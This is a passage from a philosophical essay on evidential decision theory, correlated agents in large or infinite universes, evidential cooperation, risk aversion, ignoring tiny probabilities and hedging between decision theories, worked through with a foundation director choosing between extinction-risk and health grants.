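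The rule assumes that her choice and theirs are random draws from one population, and that she starts with no idea of the share. If she is already confident that the share is close to 50%, her choice hardly changes her estimate, just as one more toss hardly changes her view of a coin she believes to be fair. She may also already have some of this evidence from her inclinations, as in the tickle defence.

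### Where the other agents might be

The director knows most about people alive now. There are about eight billion of them, though far fewer control a large grant. She can read what other foundations have funded and ask their staff what they plan to do, so she can base her estimate of δ on evidence. But the same evidence makes δ small. Many of the links are also causal, since foundations read each other's announcements, and causal links matter under every decision theory.

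Estimates of the number of future people are vastly larger, but most of those people may never face her decision. If the danger of extinction soon passes, later generations will have little reason to pay for preventing it. If the danger continues at 20% per century, there will probably be few later generations. Future people can make N large only if the risk is low enough for humanity to last and high enough that people keep making decisions like hers. They may also be able to read about what she did, which again makes some of the links between their decisions and hers causal.

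Nobody has observed a distant civilisation. How many there are depends on the size of the universe, for which cosmologists have some evidence, and on how often intelligent life evolves, of which we have one example. The evidence about δ is weaker still. Laplace's rule would give a high figure, because the director has observed no alien choices, but it is doubtful that she and an alien are draws from the same population. The case for a correlation has to rest on general considerations, for example that evolution favours minds that reason well and that there may be only a few good ways to reason about a gamble.

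Exact duplicates of the director are almost certain to choose as she does, so δ is close to 1 and the uncertainty is almost entirely about N. Wilkinson notes that if the universe is infinite in the way that leading cosmological theories imply, it contains infinitely many identical copies of every local physical phenomenon, including the director. If the universe is much smaller, she probably has no duplicates.

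In an infinite universe, N is infinite and multiplying it by δ does not give a useful number, so the director has to work with shares of agents. Wilkinson defines the share of agents with some property as the limit of that share as one counts more and more agents in a natural order, such as by position in space and time. By this measure, exact duplicates are extremely rare. A region large enough to contain one would also contain an enormous number of agents who only somewhat resemble the director, and if δ for those agents is even slightly above zero, they contribute far more to the total than the duplicate. Someone who distrusts weak correlations can still count duplicates, but should expect a much smaller effect per region.

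### Agents who choose the opposite

For anti-correlated agents, δ is negative. If δ is 1% for 51% of the 10^14 agents and −1% for the other 49%, the expected number of additional agents who choose A falls from 10^12 to 2 × 10^10. If the shares are reversed, the number is −2 × 10^10, and the director's grant is evidence that fewer such grants are made elsewhere. An error of two percentage points in the estimated share of positively correlated agents could therefore reverse the sign.

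Wilkinson accepts that we can't learn from cosmology which group is larger, but he thinks we can learn it by induction. The director knows many people whose preferences and ways of reasoning are fairly similar to hers. They often choose differently from her, but her choosing an option isn't usually evidence that they will reject it. She should expect the same of agents she hasn't met, because otherwise she would be in a surprisingly special position.

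Oesterheld reaches the same conclusion by asking how we would respond to evidence. Suppose you think that 0.1% of the agents who have considered cooperating in this way decide to do so, and you then learn that one randomly chosen agent has decided to cooperate. You would naturally raise your estimate slightly, but if that agent were negatively correlated with the rest, you would have to lower it. He also doubts that evolution would produce many agents who follow our reasoning and then do the opposite of what it recommends.

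There is also a mathematical limit on how much anti-correlation a group can contain. If Alice always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carol, then Alice and Carol always do the same. More generally, score each of n agents 1 for choosing A and 0 for not choosing it. The variance of the total score cannot be negative. It is the sum of n individual variances, none of which can exceed 1/4, and n(n − 1) covariances between pairs of agents. This gives Oesterheld's bounds:

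−1/(4(n − 1)) ≤ average covariance ≤ 1/4

If each agent is equally likely to choose either option, δ is four times the covariance. On average, an agent's choice can then be evidence of at most one fewer other agent choosing the same way, but of up to n − 1 more.

This limit applies to the average agent, and the director might be unusual. If everyone in a crowd always makes the same choice except one contrarian, who does the opposite, the average covariance is high. But the contrarian's choice is evidence that everyone else will do the opposite. The limit is reassuring only if the director has no reason to think she is the contrarian. Oesterheld states this condition and adds that the argument depends on how uncertain one is about the covariances.

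Wilkinson's induction has a similar weakness. Everyone the director has met is human, and she met many of them because they share her interests. Her acquaintances are therefore good evidence about other foundations but poor evidence about distant civilisations. I think the induction still makes it more likely than not that correlated agents are in the majority, since she has no comparable evidence to the contrary. But it doesn't establish how large the majority is, and the result depends on that size.

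Agents who reason as she does may have goals opposite to hers. Suppose she decides to accept long odds for an enormous prize, and an agent elsewhere thinks about long odds in the same way but wants his civilisation to die out. Her gamble is evidence that he will gamble too, so their decisions are positively correlated, but what he does is bad by her values. She therefore has to multiply N × δ for each group by the value of what its members would do. Agents who want their civilisation to die out are probably rare, because species whose members don't care about survival tend not to last.

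Even if correlation gives an agent a kind of influence over others, she cannot exploit it by making herself anti-correlated with them and then defecting so that they cooperate. Once she has modified herself to do the opposite of what others do, their choices determine hers, so she can no longer decide to defect. Oesterheld compares this plan to committing to output the hundredth digit of π and then writing down 6 to make that digit 6. If she was positively correlated with the others beforehand, her decision to modify herself is also evidence that they are doing the same.

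### What counts as the same decision

N and δ both depend on how the director describes what she is doing. If she is "reducing the risk of extinction", a vast number of agents may face the same decision. If she is "funding this project", perhaps a thousand do. Suppose that δ is 0.1% for 10^14 agents under the first description and 50% for 1,000 agents under the second. The expected number of additional agents who choose as she does is then 10^11 under the first and 500 under the second. The larger number is less informative, because agents who match her only on the broad description will fund all sorts of projects, including some that make extinction more likely.

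In principle, EDT avoids the problem because one conditions on the exact act and everything else one knows, which includes every description that fits the act. But nobody can calculate the resulting probabilities, so in practice the director has to decide which similarities to generalise from. Oesterheld compares this to a well-known difficulty in Kant's ethics. Kant asks whether everyone could act on the principle behind one's action, and it is hard to say which principle that is. Oesterheld thinks the question about correlations, unlike Kant's, probably has a correct answer. It would follow from a full theory of decisions and of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains her, but nobody has such a theory.

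He does offer the useful rule that an action taken only for a certain reason is no evidence about what agents who don't share that reason will do. If you see a friend with a wounded right arm bandage it with her left hand, you expect a stranger with a wounded left arm to stop the bleeding too, not to bandage his right arm. Similarly, a player named Dennis can't do well in the donation game by adopting the policy "give, unless your name is Dennis", because his reason for adopting it, to gain at the others' expense, leads a player named Dana to adopt "give, unless your name is Dana".

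The rule also applies to noncausal reasoning itself. If the director makes the extinction-risk grant only because she counts correlated agents, her choice is no evidence about the choices of people who think counting them is absurd. This could make N much smaller than the number of agents who face her decision, since few people have heard of the idea.

If she makes the grant because it has the higher expected value, her choice is evidence about agents who compare expected values. Some of them live in safer civilisations, where a health grant has the higher expected value. Suppose her choice is evidence that 10^12 more agents will make whichever grant has the higher expected value, and suppose this is an extinction-risk grant in 30% of cases. She should then count 3 × 10^11 additional extinction-risk grants and 7 × 10^11 additional grants of other kinds. If she instead makes the grant because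 her sister runs the project, her choice is evidence about people who favour their relatives.

### Cooperating with agents who want something else

The director can also ask whether correlated agents with other values would help her if she helped them. Oesterheld argues that they would, in a proposal now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In his example, one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a flourishing society of artists and scientists, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with broader values. Another agent elsewhere cares about art and lives in a world already full of it, where she could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little that she values. If each agent takes her own choice as evidence of the other's, both do better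 by helping.

Under the proposal, an agent might help someone who can do nothing for her, because her choice is also evidence about what others who can help her will do. The agents must care about what happens in distant places, and be able to guess what the others value and provide it. According to Oesterheld, everyone should then maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperating agents' values.

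Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turns this into a bargaining problem between many players, each of whom has a type. A type consists of a player's values and circumstances. If there are many players, what each does in her own world hardly matters to her total, and a compromise benefits type t if

Σ P(t′ | t) × (gain to t from each player of type t′ who compromises) ≥ P(t | t) × (loss to t from each player of type t who compromises)

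The sum is over all types other than t, and P(t′ | t) is the probability a player of type t assigns to any given other player having type t′. If she is certain that everyone shares her type, the left side is zero and there is nothing to trade.

The gains fall quickly as the other type becomes less likely. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types divide their resources between their own goals and each other's, and the benefit to either goal grows with the square root of what it receives. If each type thinks half the other players are of the opposite type, both gain about 41% from the best equal compromise. The gain drops to about 5% if each thinks a quarter are, and to 0.6% if each thinks a tenth are. Each type expects fewer partners and gives each partner less, so the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the probability. The gain falls more slowly if the benefits are logarithmic.

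The players also have to settle on the same compromise without talking. Treutlein shows that unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, some could do better without making anyone worse off. He suggests that they might independently choose the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over having no deal. But some players can occasionally do better by leaving that deal and compromising only among themselves. The players therefore need to share much more than a willingness to cooperate, and they are less likely to share such a specific plan.

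Treutlein's model uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which everyone's action has the best conditional expected value given their shared beliefs about how the actions are correlated. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium, and so can any outcome that is better for some players and worse for none than what they would get by choosing independently. Cooperation is therefore consistent if the agents believe in the right correlations, but the model does not show that these correlations exist or that the agents should believe in them.

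DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that we should plausibly expect agents to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, an earlier post, argues that the agents correlated with a given person either roughly share her values, which leaves little to trade, or have values she can hardly predict, so she doesn't know what to offer. Its author considers DiGiovanni's version better.

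The larger the gain from helping is relative to the loss, the stronger this objection has to be. In the example of suffering and art, suppose that equally many agents hold each set of values. Let δₛ be the shift in the choices of agents who share the first agent's values, and δₒ the shift in the choices of the others. Her decision to help is evidence of a loss of 1 × δₛ and a gain of 100 × δₒ per pair of agents, so helping is worthwhile unless δₛ is more than 100 times δₒ. If the gain were 2 × δₒ instead, helping would be a mistake whenever δₛ was more than twice δₒ.

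The rule about reasons makes DiGiovanni's view plausible, even though, as Oesterheld would reply, agents who use the same decision theory can have all kinds of values. Agents with different values can share the reason "I will compromise because this advances my goals, whatever they are," but real people seldom decide so abstractly. If she compromises partly because she finds the artists' society appealing, she can infer little from her choice about whether a lover of art would relieve suffering. In my view, this makes ECL a weak basis for choosing between grants unless the gains from trade are very large.

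It weakens the simpler argument about extinction much less. The director wants to know how many agents will try to protect their civilisations if she does, especially agents who share her concern for survival. If she is more strongly correlated with them than with others, she should raise her estimate of the good done by correlated agents.

### What experiments have measured

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose actions that are evidence of a good outcome but don't cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after physical exercise. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told that they tolerate it worse. On the second trial, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was associated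 with a long life.

Their second experiment was about voting and had 315 undergraduates. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous student notes, the participants imagined supporting one of two parties with 4 million supporters each, in a country that also had 4 million independents. One group read that the independents would decide the election, because supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates. The other group read that the independents were evenly split, so the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win. A single vote had the same causal effect in both cases, but only in the second could a participant regard her own decision to vote as a sign that her side would win. More participants said they would vote in the second case.

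*Thinking through uncertainty (1992)* discusses similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem under the name "quasi-magical thinking". These experiments suggest that many people give weight to what their choices are evidence of, but they don't show how strong that evidence is. If δ were 1% among the 4 million imaginary supporters, one supporter's decision to vote would be evidence of 40,000 additional votes, but if δ were one in 4 million, it would be evidence of only one. Quattrone and Tversky compared people's answers to two stories, which isn't enough to calculate δ. The participants may also have greatly overestimated how much their own decisions revealed.

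Researchers have also put Newcomb-like problems to language models, and Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of such questions in 2024. A model's answers can show which option it favours and how well it follows the reasoning. But models may agree because they are copies of one another or because their developers trained them on similar text. The director can't infer from either kind of agreement how strongly her choice correlates with another foundation's, let alone a distant civilisation's.

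Researchers could measure δ more directly for foundations. The director could forecast what each of a hundred similar foundations will do if she makes the extinction-risk grant, and what each will do if she doesn't. After many directors had done this for many decisions, researchers could check whether the forecasts for the choices they actually made were more accurate than forecasts based on everything else they knew. Researchers would find it hard to detect a δ much below 1% even with a large study, and they couldn't check the forecasts for civilisations beyond our reach, which account for most of the 10^14 agents.

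## How correlated decisions turn small chances into large ones

Suppose the director decides that 10^12 agents in separate worlds, herself included, will choose as she does. Each extinction-risk grant lowers the risk in its own world by one in a trillion, and whether one grant succeeds has no bearing on whether another does. Each grant has a 1 − 10^-12 chance of making no difference, so the chance that at least one of them averts an extinction is

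1 − (1 − 10^-12)^(10^12) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

where e is about 2.718. With 10^13 agents, the chance is 1 − 1/e^10, or about 99.995%. Under CDT, the director's grant still has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of achieving anything. Under EDT, and under FDT if the agents share her way of deciding, she is now choosing for a group that will probably succeed.

The health grants multiply as well, though:

| Worlds with matching choices | Chance that at least one extinction is averted | Expected lives from extinction-risk grants | Expected lives from health grants |
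|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-12 | 10^4 | 10^3 |
| 10^10 | 1% | 10^14 | 10^13 |
| 10^12 | 63% | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| 10^13 | 99.995% | 10^17 | 10^16 |

The extinction-risk grants are ahead by ten to one in every row. If the values of separate worlds add up and everyone faces the same problem, the number of agents multiplies the value of both options equally and cancels out. A risk-neutral director therefore ranks the grants as she did before she heard of correlated agents, and the 63% gives her no additional reason to choose the extinction-risk grant.

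Correlation between decisions can matter a lot to someone who isn't risk neutral, such as the director described earlier, who ignores chances below 1 in 10^10. A hundred matching worlds are enough to raise the chance to her threshold.

The calculation also assumes that nobody makes the extinction-risk grant unless she does. If there are instead 10^14 agents, of whom 51% make the grant if she does and 50% if she doesn't, they avert on average about 51 extinctions if she makes it and 50 if she doesn't. The chance of averting at least one is practically 100% either way. Each total typically varies by about seven by chance, so if we drew one outcome at random from each case, the one in which she makes the grant would be better only about 52% of the time. Raising this to 98% would require about 5 × 10^16 agents. Weak correlations are enough to make the expected number of additional grants large,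 but many more agents are needed before those grants reliably make a visible difference to the number of extinctions averted.

### Contributions that combine in one world

Correlation can change even a risk-neutral director's ranking when the other agents live in her own world and their contributions combine. Suppose a global vaccine reserve goes ahead only if at least 1,000 foundations pay for it. The reserve would then lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. That reduction is worth 10^7 lives, or 10,000 per foundation if exactly 1,000 pay. There are 2,000 foundations, and each could instead save 1,000 lives with a health grant.

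Under CDT, the director's money matters only if exactly 999 of the others contribute. Under EDT, she also considers what her choice reveals about them. Suppose each of the others is 20 percentage points more likely to contribute if she does. About 400 more of them then contribute, so together with hers about 401 health grants are lost, which would have saved 401,000 lives. Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the shift begins:

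| Others who contribute if she doesn't | Others who contribute if she does | Does the reserve go ahead? | Lives gained from the reserve | Lives lost from health grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | No, in either case | 0 | 401,000 |
| 40% | 60% | Only if she contributes | 10,000,000 | 401,000 |
| 70% | 90% | Yes, in either case | 0 | 401,000 |

These verdicts are practically certain if the foundations decide independently once we fix the percentages. At every percentage in the table, the chance that exactly 999 others contribute is below 10^-19, so a follower of CDT always makes the health grant. A follower of EDT contributes in the middle case, and in the other two she has much stronger reasons not to contribute than a follower of CDT does.

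A follower of CDT might contribute if she were less sure what the others will do. If she thinks every number of other contributors from 0 to 1,999 is equally likely, the chance that exactly 999 others contribute is 1 in 2,000. Her contribution then saves 5,000 lives in expectation, five times as many as her health grant. She can justify joining a large project without noncausal reasoning if there is a reasonable chance that the project is close to its threshold.

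Contributions in the same world can also make each other redundant. If an asteroid is approaching and each interceptor has an independent 1% chance of stopping it, 500 interceptors together have a 99.3% chance, and one more adds only 0.007 percentage points. Grants in separate worlds never make each other redundant, because each would prevent a different extinction.

### Wilkinson's argument for risk neutrality

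Wilkinson argues that if EDT is true, we should be risk neutral in practice when making moral decisions. In his example, a rescuer can either save one drowning person for certain or spin a roulette wheel with 37 slots and save 38 people if the ball lands on zero. The gamble saves about 1.03 lives on average (38/37), so a risk-neutral rescuer spins the wheel. Many people would rather save the one person than run a 97% risk of saving nobody.

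Wilkinson considers two ways to justify this preference. In expected utility theory, a rescuer can give each additional life less utility than the last. If the utility of saving v lives is √v, the certain rescue has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble has √38/37, or about 0.17. The theory is used here to represent attitudes to risk, so the utility need not measure how good it is to save v lives.

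The alternative is Buchak's theory, which adjusts the probabilities. One lists an option's possible values from lowest to highest, u₁, u₂ and so on, and calculates

Risk-weighted value = u₁ + Σ (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁) × r(P(at least uⱼ))

The sum begins at j = 2. The function r turns the probability of doing at least that well into a weight. If r(p) = p², the gamble scores 38 × (1/37)², or about 0.03, compared with 1 for the certain rescue.

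Under EDT, the rescuer should consider everyone whose choice is correlated with hers. Suppose n rescuers face the same decision in different places and all choose alike. If they take the certain option, they save n people. If they all gamble and n is large, the average number saved per rescuer is very likely to be close to 1.03, by the law of large numbers. With 1,000 rescuers, the total typically differs from its expected value by about 19%. With a million, it differs by only 0.6%, so the gamble is almost certain to save more people than the certain option.

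| Rescuers | Certain rescue, √v | Gamble, √v | Certain rescue, p² | Gamble, p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 1,000 | 917 |
| 100,000 | 316.2 | 320.5 | 100,000 | 101,600 |

With square-root utility, the verdict changes at about 360 rescuers. Wilkinson says that 1,000 repetitions are enough on both theories, but someone who squares the probabilities needs about 16,500. The number is so large because the gamble's expected advantage is less than 3%. In the foundation director's case, the expected advantage is ten to one. With either attitude, she switches to the extinction-risk grant at about 1.1 × 10^11 matching worlds, counting only the lives that the grants add.

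Philosophers had already used the law of large numbers to argue that someone who makes many decisions in her life should maximise expected value. Wilkinson defends risk aversion against that argument in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*. A person makes relatively few decisions, some of them have unusually high stakes, and those near the end of her life have few others to balance them. The argument also works only if she follows the plan that looked best at the start, even when a single choice in it no longer appeals to her. EDT avoids several of these difficulties because the repetitions come from other people's decisions, so nobody has to make thousands of choices in one lifetime or keep to a plan for decades.

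### Where a finite number is not enough

Wilkinson accepts that, for any finite number of rescuers, a sufficiently risk-averse person will still prefer the certain rescue, even though the gamble has the higher expected value. If the gamble saved 37 people instead of 38, the two options would have the same expected value, and no finite number of repetitions would lead a risk-averse rescuer to prefer the gamble.

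Under some attitudes to risk, the certain rescue remains better than the gamble however many rescuers face the choice, even when the gamble has a higher expected value. Suppose the utility of saving v lives is 1 − 2^-v, which approaches a ceiling of 1. If n rescuers each save one person, the utility is 2^-n below the ceiling. If they all gamble, the expected utility is about (36/37)^n below it. Each additional rescuer halves the gap in the first case and reduces it by less than 3% in the second, so the certain rescue always has the higher expected utility. Economists call this attitude constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's caution about a given gamble does not depend on how much she already has.

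The ceiling considered earlier, C × (1 − e^(−n/C)), has the same form. If C is 10^12 lives, the health grant stays ahead in any finite number of matching worlds. The extinction-risk grant is already ahead in one world if C is 10^16, and adding matching worlds keeps it ahead. The 63% figure therefore doesn't change the verdict for someone who accepts this ceiling.

On Buchak's theory, a rescuer can also attach special importance to certainty. Suppose she gives every probability below 1 half its usual weight but gives certainty full weight. The gamble never guarantees that anyone is saved, so for n rescuers it scores about 0.51n, half its expected value, while the certain rescue scores n. By the law of large numbers, increasing n can make a good result as likely as we want, but no finite n makes it certain.

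### Infinitely many agents

Wilkinson's main argument concerns an infinite universe, where infinitely many rescuers face the same choice. He doesn't assume that a pattern that holds for every finite number must also hold at infinity, since such patterns can fail. For example, repeatedly doubling a square's width and halving its height never changes its area, but the shape approaches a line, which has no area.

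Wilkinson instead compares the two infinite worlds using Expansionism's growing sphere. Each additional rescuer adds an average of 1/37 of a life to the gamble's lead. If the results are independent, the strong law of large numbers implies that, with probability 1, this lead eventually becomes positive and grows without limit. The world in which the correlated rescuers gamble is therefore better with probability 1. Even a cautious person has no reason to reject an option that is certain to turn out better, so Wilkinson concludes that everyone should gamble. The argument still works if a minority of the rescuers are anti-correlated.

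If the gamble saves 37 people instead, its lead never stops crossing zero. Expansionism then ranks neither world above the other. Under expected value theory, the two options are equally good, which is a stronger verdict than expansionism's but not an opposite one.

The universe may not be infinite, and if it contains only finitely many correlated rescuers, the gamble could turn out worse by some finite amount. Wilkinson replies that the gamble still has a chance of being infinitely better, and that even a 0.1% credence in infinitely many rescuers is enough to justify it. People who ignore tiny probabilities can't easily dismiss this argument, because 0.1% is far above the thresholds of Condorcet, Borel and Monton. But someone who puts a ceiling on value can reject it, because she denies that an infinite gain has infinite utility. Wilkinson considers that attitude extreme at these probabilities,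 but people accept a ceiling partly so that unlimited prizes don't determine every choice.

Wilkinson allows that a reader who finds risk neutrality absurd can treat the argument as a reason to reject EDT. Whether this is a good reason depends on why risk neutrality seems absurd. If the rescuer worries that more people will die overall, EDT reassures her, because the matching gambles save more people. She is still cautious, but very little overall risk remains.

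It is harder to accept that a lifeguard should need to know cosmology to decide whom to save. With square-root utility and EDT, she should save the one person if the universe contains 100 matching lifeguards and spin the wheel if it contains 1,000, even though the people in front of her are the same in both cases. Wilkinson makes a similar objection to some alternatives to fanaticism, which require a donor to study ancient Egypt. A risk-neutral lifeguard avoids the problem, as does a follower of CDT who considers only the people she can affect. Anyone who accepts both EDT and risk aversion has to explain why distant lifeguards should matter so much.

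### When success depends on a shared fact

So far, the results in different worlds have been independent. But the foundation may be funding a shield that works only if some principle of physics is true. The same physics holds in all the matching worlds, so all the shields work or none do. If the director gives the principle a probability of 1 in 10^12, and the shield is certain to make the difference if the principle is true, then the chance that any extinction is averted stays at 1 in 10^12, even with 10^12 matching worlds.

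A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^12 worlds with 10^16 future lives each still has an expected value of 10^16 lives, so a risk-neutral director has no reason to care whether the successes are independent. Independence does matter to a director who ignores chances below 1 in 10^10, and she makes the health grant however many agents match her.

Most projects depend on both shared facts and local luck. Let s be the probability that the shared facts allow the measure to work, and l the chance that a given grant then makes the difference. If N agents choose alike, the chance of at least one success is

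s × (1 − (1 − l)^N)

This can never be higher than s. In the following table, there are 10^12 agents, and each grant has the same overall chance of success, s × l = 10^-12.

| Chance that the shared facts are favourable | Chance of local success if they are | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-12 | 63% |
| 1% | 10^-10 | 1% |
| 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| 10^-12 | 1 | 10^-12 |

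Someone who ignores probabilities below Condorcet's threshold of about 10^-5 would count the chance of success in the first two rows and ignore it in the last two. She therefore needs to know both how unlikely a grant is to succeed and why.

Wilkinson responds to the problem of dependent results with a theorem that Sergei Bernstein published in 1927. The law of large numbers can still hold if the results have limited variance and their correlation fades towards zero as the agents get further apart. Wilkinson thinks this is plausible, because the result of a rescue here is weaker evidence about rescues in more distant places.

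The assumption that the correlation between distant results fades to zero is reasonable for weather, equipment failures and roulette spins. It is much less convincing for physics, the mathematics behind a safety method, or the general difficulty of controlling advanced AI. Such facts may be the same a billion light years away as they are here. If they affect whether a measure works, the correlation doesn't fade to zero, so the theorem doesn't apply.

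Considering the shared facts first can repair the argument. The director lists the ways those facts might be and works out the average result per world for each. If only local luck is uncertain once the facts are fixed, and it is independent from world to world, a large number of agents will almost certainly get close to that average. She then applies her attitude to risk to the remaining uncertainty about which facts are true, which the repetitions have not reduced.

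In the rescue example, suppose there is a 50% chance that every wheel is rigged against the rescuers. If the wheels are not rigged, the chance of winning is 2/37, so the overall chance is still 1/37. With a very large number n of rescuers, gambling saves about 2.05 lives per rescuer if the wheels are fair and none if they are rigged. If we use square-root utility and divide the scores by √n, gambling scores 0.5 × √2.05, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for the certain rescue. If we instead square the probabilities, gambling scores 0.25 × 2.05, or about 0.51 per rescuer, again compared with 1. On both theories, a risk-averse rescuer saves the one person even if there are infinitely many others like her.

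The foundation's extinction-risk grant has a larger advantage, so it can tolerate more uncertainty about shared facts. If these are favourable with probability s, each grant then adds 10,000/s lives on average, and otherwise it adds none. After dividing out the number of worlds, the comparison is:

- With square-root utility, s × √(10,000/s) = 100√s for the extinction-risk grant and √1,000 ≈ 31.6 for the health grant.
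- With squared probabilities, s² × (10,000/s) = 10,000s for the extinction-risk grant and 1,000 for the health grant.

With both attitudes, the director chooses the extinction-risk grant only if s is above 10%. This condition can be hard to meet, because s is the probability that every shared fact on which the grant's value depends is true. For example, the grant's value may depend on a particular technology working and on a long, safe future being possible. If the director thinks each of these is 30% likely and they are independent, s is only 9%.

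The director can't avoid this even in an infinite universe. If the shared facts are favourable, the extinction-risk grants make the world infinitely better, but if they are unfavourable, infinitely many health grants would have been better. Neither option is certain to have the better result, and the infinite gain must be compared with an infinite loss. EDT therefore supports risk neutrality about local luck in a large universe, but it does not show that the director should be risk neutral about the facts all the worlds share.

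### One act or a group's acts together

A director who ignores tiny chances also has to decide whether to apply her threshold to her own act or to everything the group does. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally. She considers the strongest objection to longtermism to be that each person's chance of affecting whether humanity survives is too small to count.

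The objection relies on the rule the director used earlier to justify the health grant. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen points out that rules of this kind can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

We can see how this happens with three hypothetical grants and a threshold of 1 in 10^10. The first grant lowers extinction risk by 1.5 in 10^10. The second lowers it by 0.75 in 10^10 and saves 1,000 people. The third, a health grant, saves 2,000 people and does not affect extinction risk.

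| Comparison | Difference in extinction risk | Better grant on this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk grant and health grant | 1.5 in 10^10, counted | Extinction-risk grant |
| Health grant and mixed grant | 0.75 in 10^10, ignored | Health grant |
| Mixed grant and extinction-risk grant | 0.75 in 10^10, ignored | Mixed grant |

If the director compares the grants in pairs, each is worse than one of the others, so the rule does not determine which one she should make.

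Kosonen's main objection to ignoring small chances is that it can lead a group to disaster. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many operators can each launch an interceptor at a small cost. Each interceptor has a tiny chance of stopping the asteroid, but enough of them would probably succeed. If every operator ignores the small chance that their own interceptor makes the difference, nobody launches and the asteroid almost certainly hits. The billion donors considered earlier had the same problem.

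A follower of probability discounting could avoid this result by asking whether the group has a substantial chance of success. Kosonen argues that this solution would also justify work on preventing extinction, because the people doing this work probably have a substantial chance between them. Without such a solution, the asteroid case is a strong reason to doubt the discounting rule. She concludes that the rule does not undermine longtermism either way.

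A reader who comments on *Summary*, a digest of Kosonen's paper, isn't persuaded that the group's probability should matter. The operator controls one interceptor, so someone who judges acts only by their consequences compares what will probably happen if she launches it with what will probably happen if she doesn't. The probability of success if everyone launches applies to an option she doesn't have. The reader considers rule utilitarianism, which says to follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them, but sees little reason to care what would happen if people did things they are not going to do.

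EDT gives an answer without treating the group as a decision-maker, because the operator's own launch is evidence about what the others will do. EDT also determines who belongs to the group, since other operators count in proportion to how strongly their choices correlate with hers. If she knows that they will ignore the asteroid whatever she does, their interceptors add nothing to her calculation, even though it would be best if every operator launched.

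The commenter doubts that this makes enough difference unless one includes agents across a very large universe. Whether it does depends on the threshold. According to *Summary*, Kosonen calculates that $10,000 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, and that $1 billion lowers it by at least 1 in 100,000. Suppose the $1 billion comes from 100,000 donors who give $10,000 each. With a threshold of 1 in a billion, a donor needs her choice to be evidence of about nine more donations, so a δ of 0.01% is enough. With Condorcet's exact threshold of 1 in 144,768, she needs about 69,000 more, or a δ of about 69%. Correlations with other people on Earth could plausibly meet the first requirement but could hardly meet the second.

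The group's total chance also depends on why each member is likely to fail. The interceptors can succeed together because each might miss for its own reasons. By contrast, a trillion Pascals in different worlds might each meet a mugger who promises him 10^18 happy days. If their doubt is mostly about whether such magic exists at all, the chance that any of them receives the reward is still close to 10^-16. Someone who applies her threshold to the group's acts as a whole can therefore launch an interceptor and still refuse to pay the mugger.

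## Acting when unsure which decision theory is right

MacAskill and colleagues argue that a director who has some credence in EDT and cares about people everywhere should include correlated agents in her calculation, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. Their argument, the Evidentialist's Wager, is that far more is at stake under EDT than under CDT, so she should usually act on EDT.

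Their main example, Moral Newcomb, is a version of Newcomb's problem with lives instead of money. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only Box B, and nothing if it expected her to take both.

| | Ten doses in box B | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | 10 lives | 0 lives |
| Take both boxes | 11 lives | 1 life |

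Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life whatever box B contains, so one life is at stake. Under EDT, taking only box B saves an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both saves an expected 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, so 8.8 lives are at stake.

Hedging means weighting several decision theories by one's credence in each and what is at stake on each. The simplest way is to multiply each theory's stakes by one's credence in it. An agent with 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT gets 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 in favour of taking one box and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of taking both, so she takes both. The two sides would be equal if the stakes under EDT were 11.25 times larger.

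Correlated agents can make the stakes under EDT that large. Suppose that N other agents face the same problem, and that each is one percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. Each of them adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT and nothing under CDT. The stakes under EDT are then 8.8 × (1 + 0.01N), which is 11.25 times the original figure when N is 1,025. If N is larger than that, she should take one box.

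| Credence in EDT | Correlated agents needed, if each is shifted by 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 1% | 1,025 |
| 0.1% | about 11,000 |
| One in a million | about 11 million |
| One in a trillion | about 11 trillion |

The 10^14 agents in the earlier example would be enough for every row. MacAskill and colleagues add that the argument also works for someone unsure whether to accept CDT or FDT, though she could count only agents who share her way of deciding.

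### The case for hedging

The Wager fails if people should do whatever the correct decision theory recommends, even when they are unsure which theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues give three arguments against this view.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem box A holds $980,000, box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is 99% reliable. Under EDT, taking both boxes and taking only box B each have an expected value of $990,000. An agent with 90% credence in EDT should therefore take both boxes, which loses nothing if EDT is right and gains $980,000 if CDT is right. Now suppose that box A is empty. The two choices are equally good under CDT, but taking only box B is worth $980,000 more under EDT, so even an agent with 90% credence in CDT should take only box B. Both verdicts seem obvious, but neither theory alone supports both.

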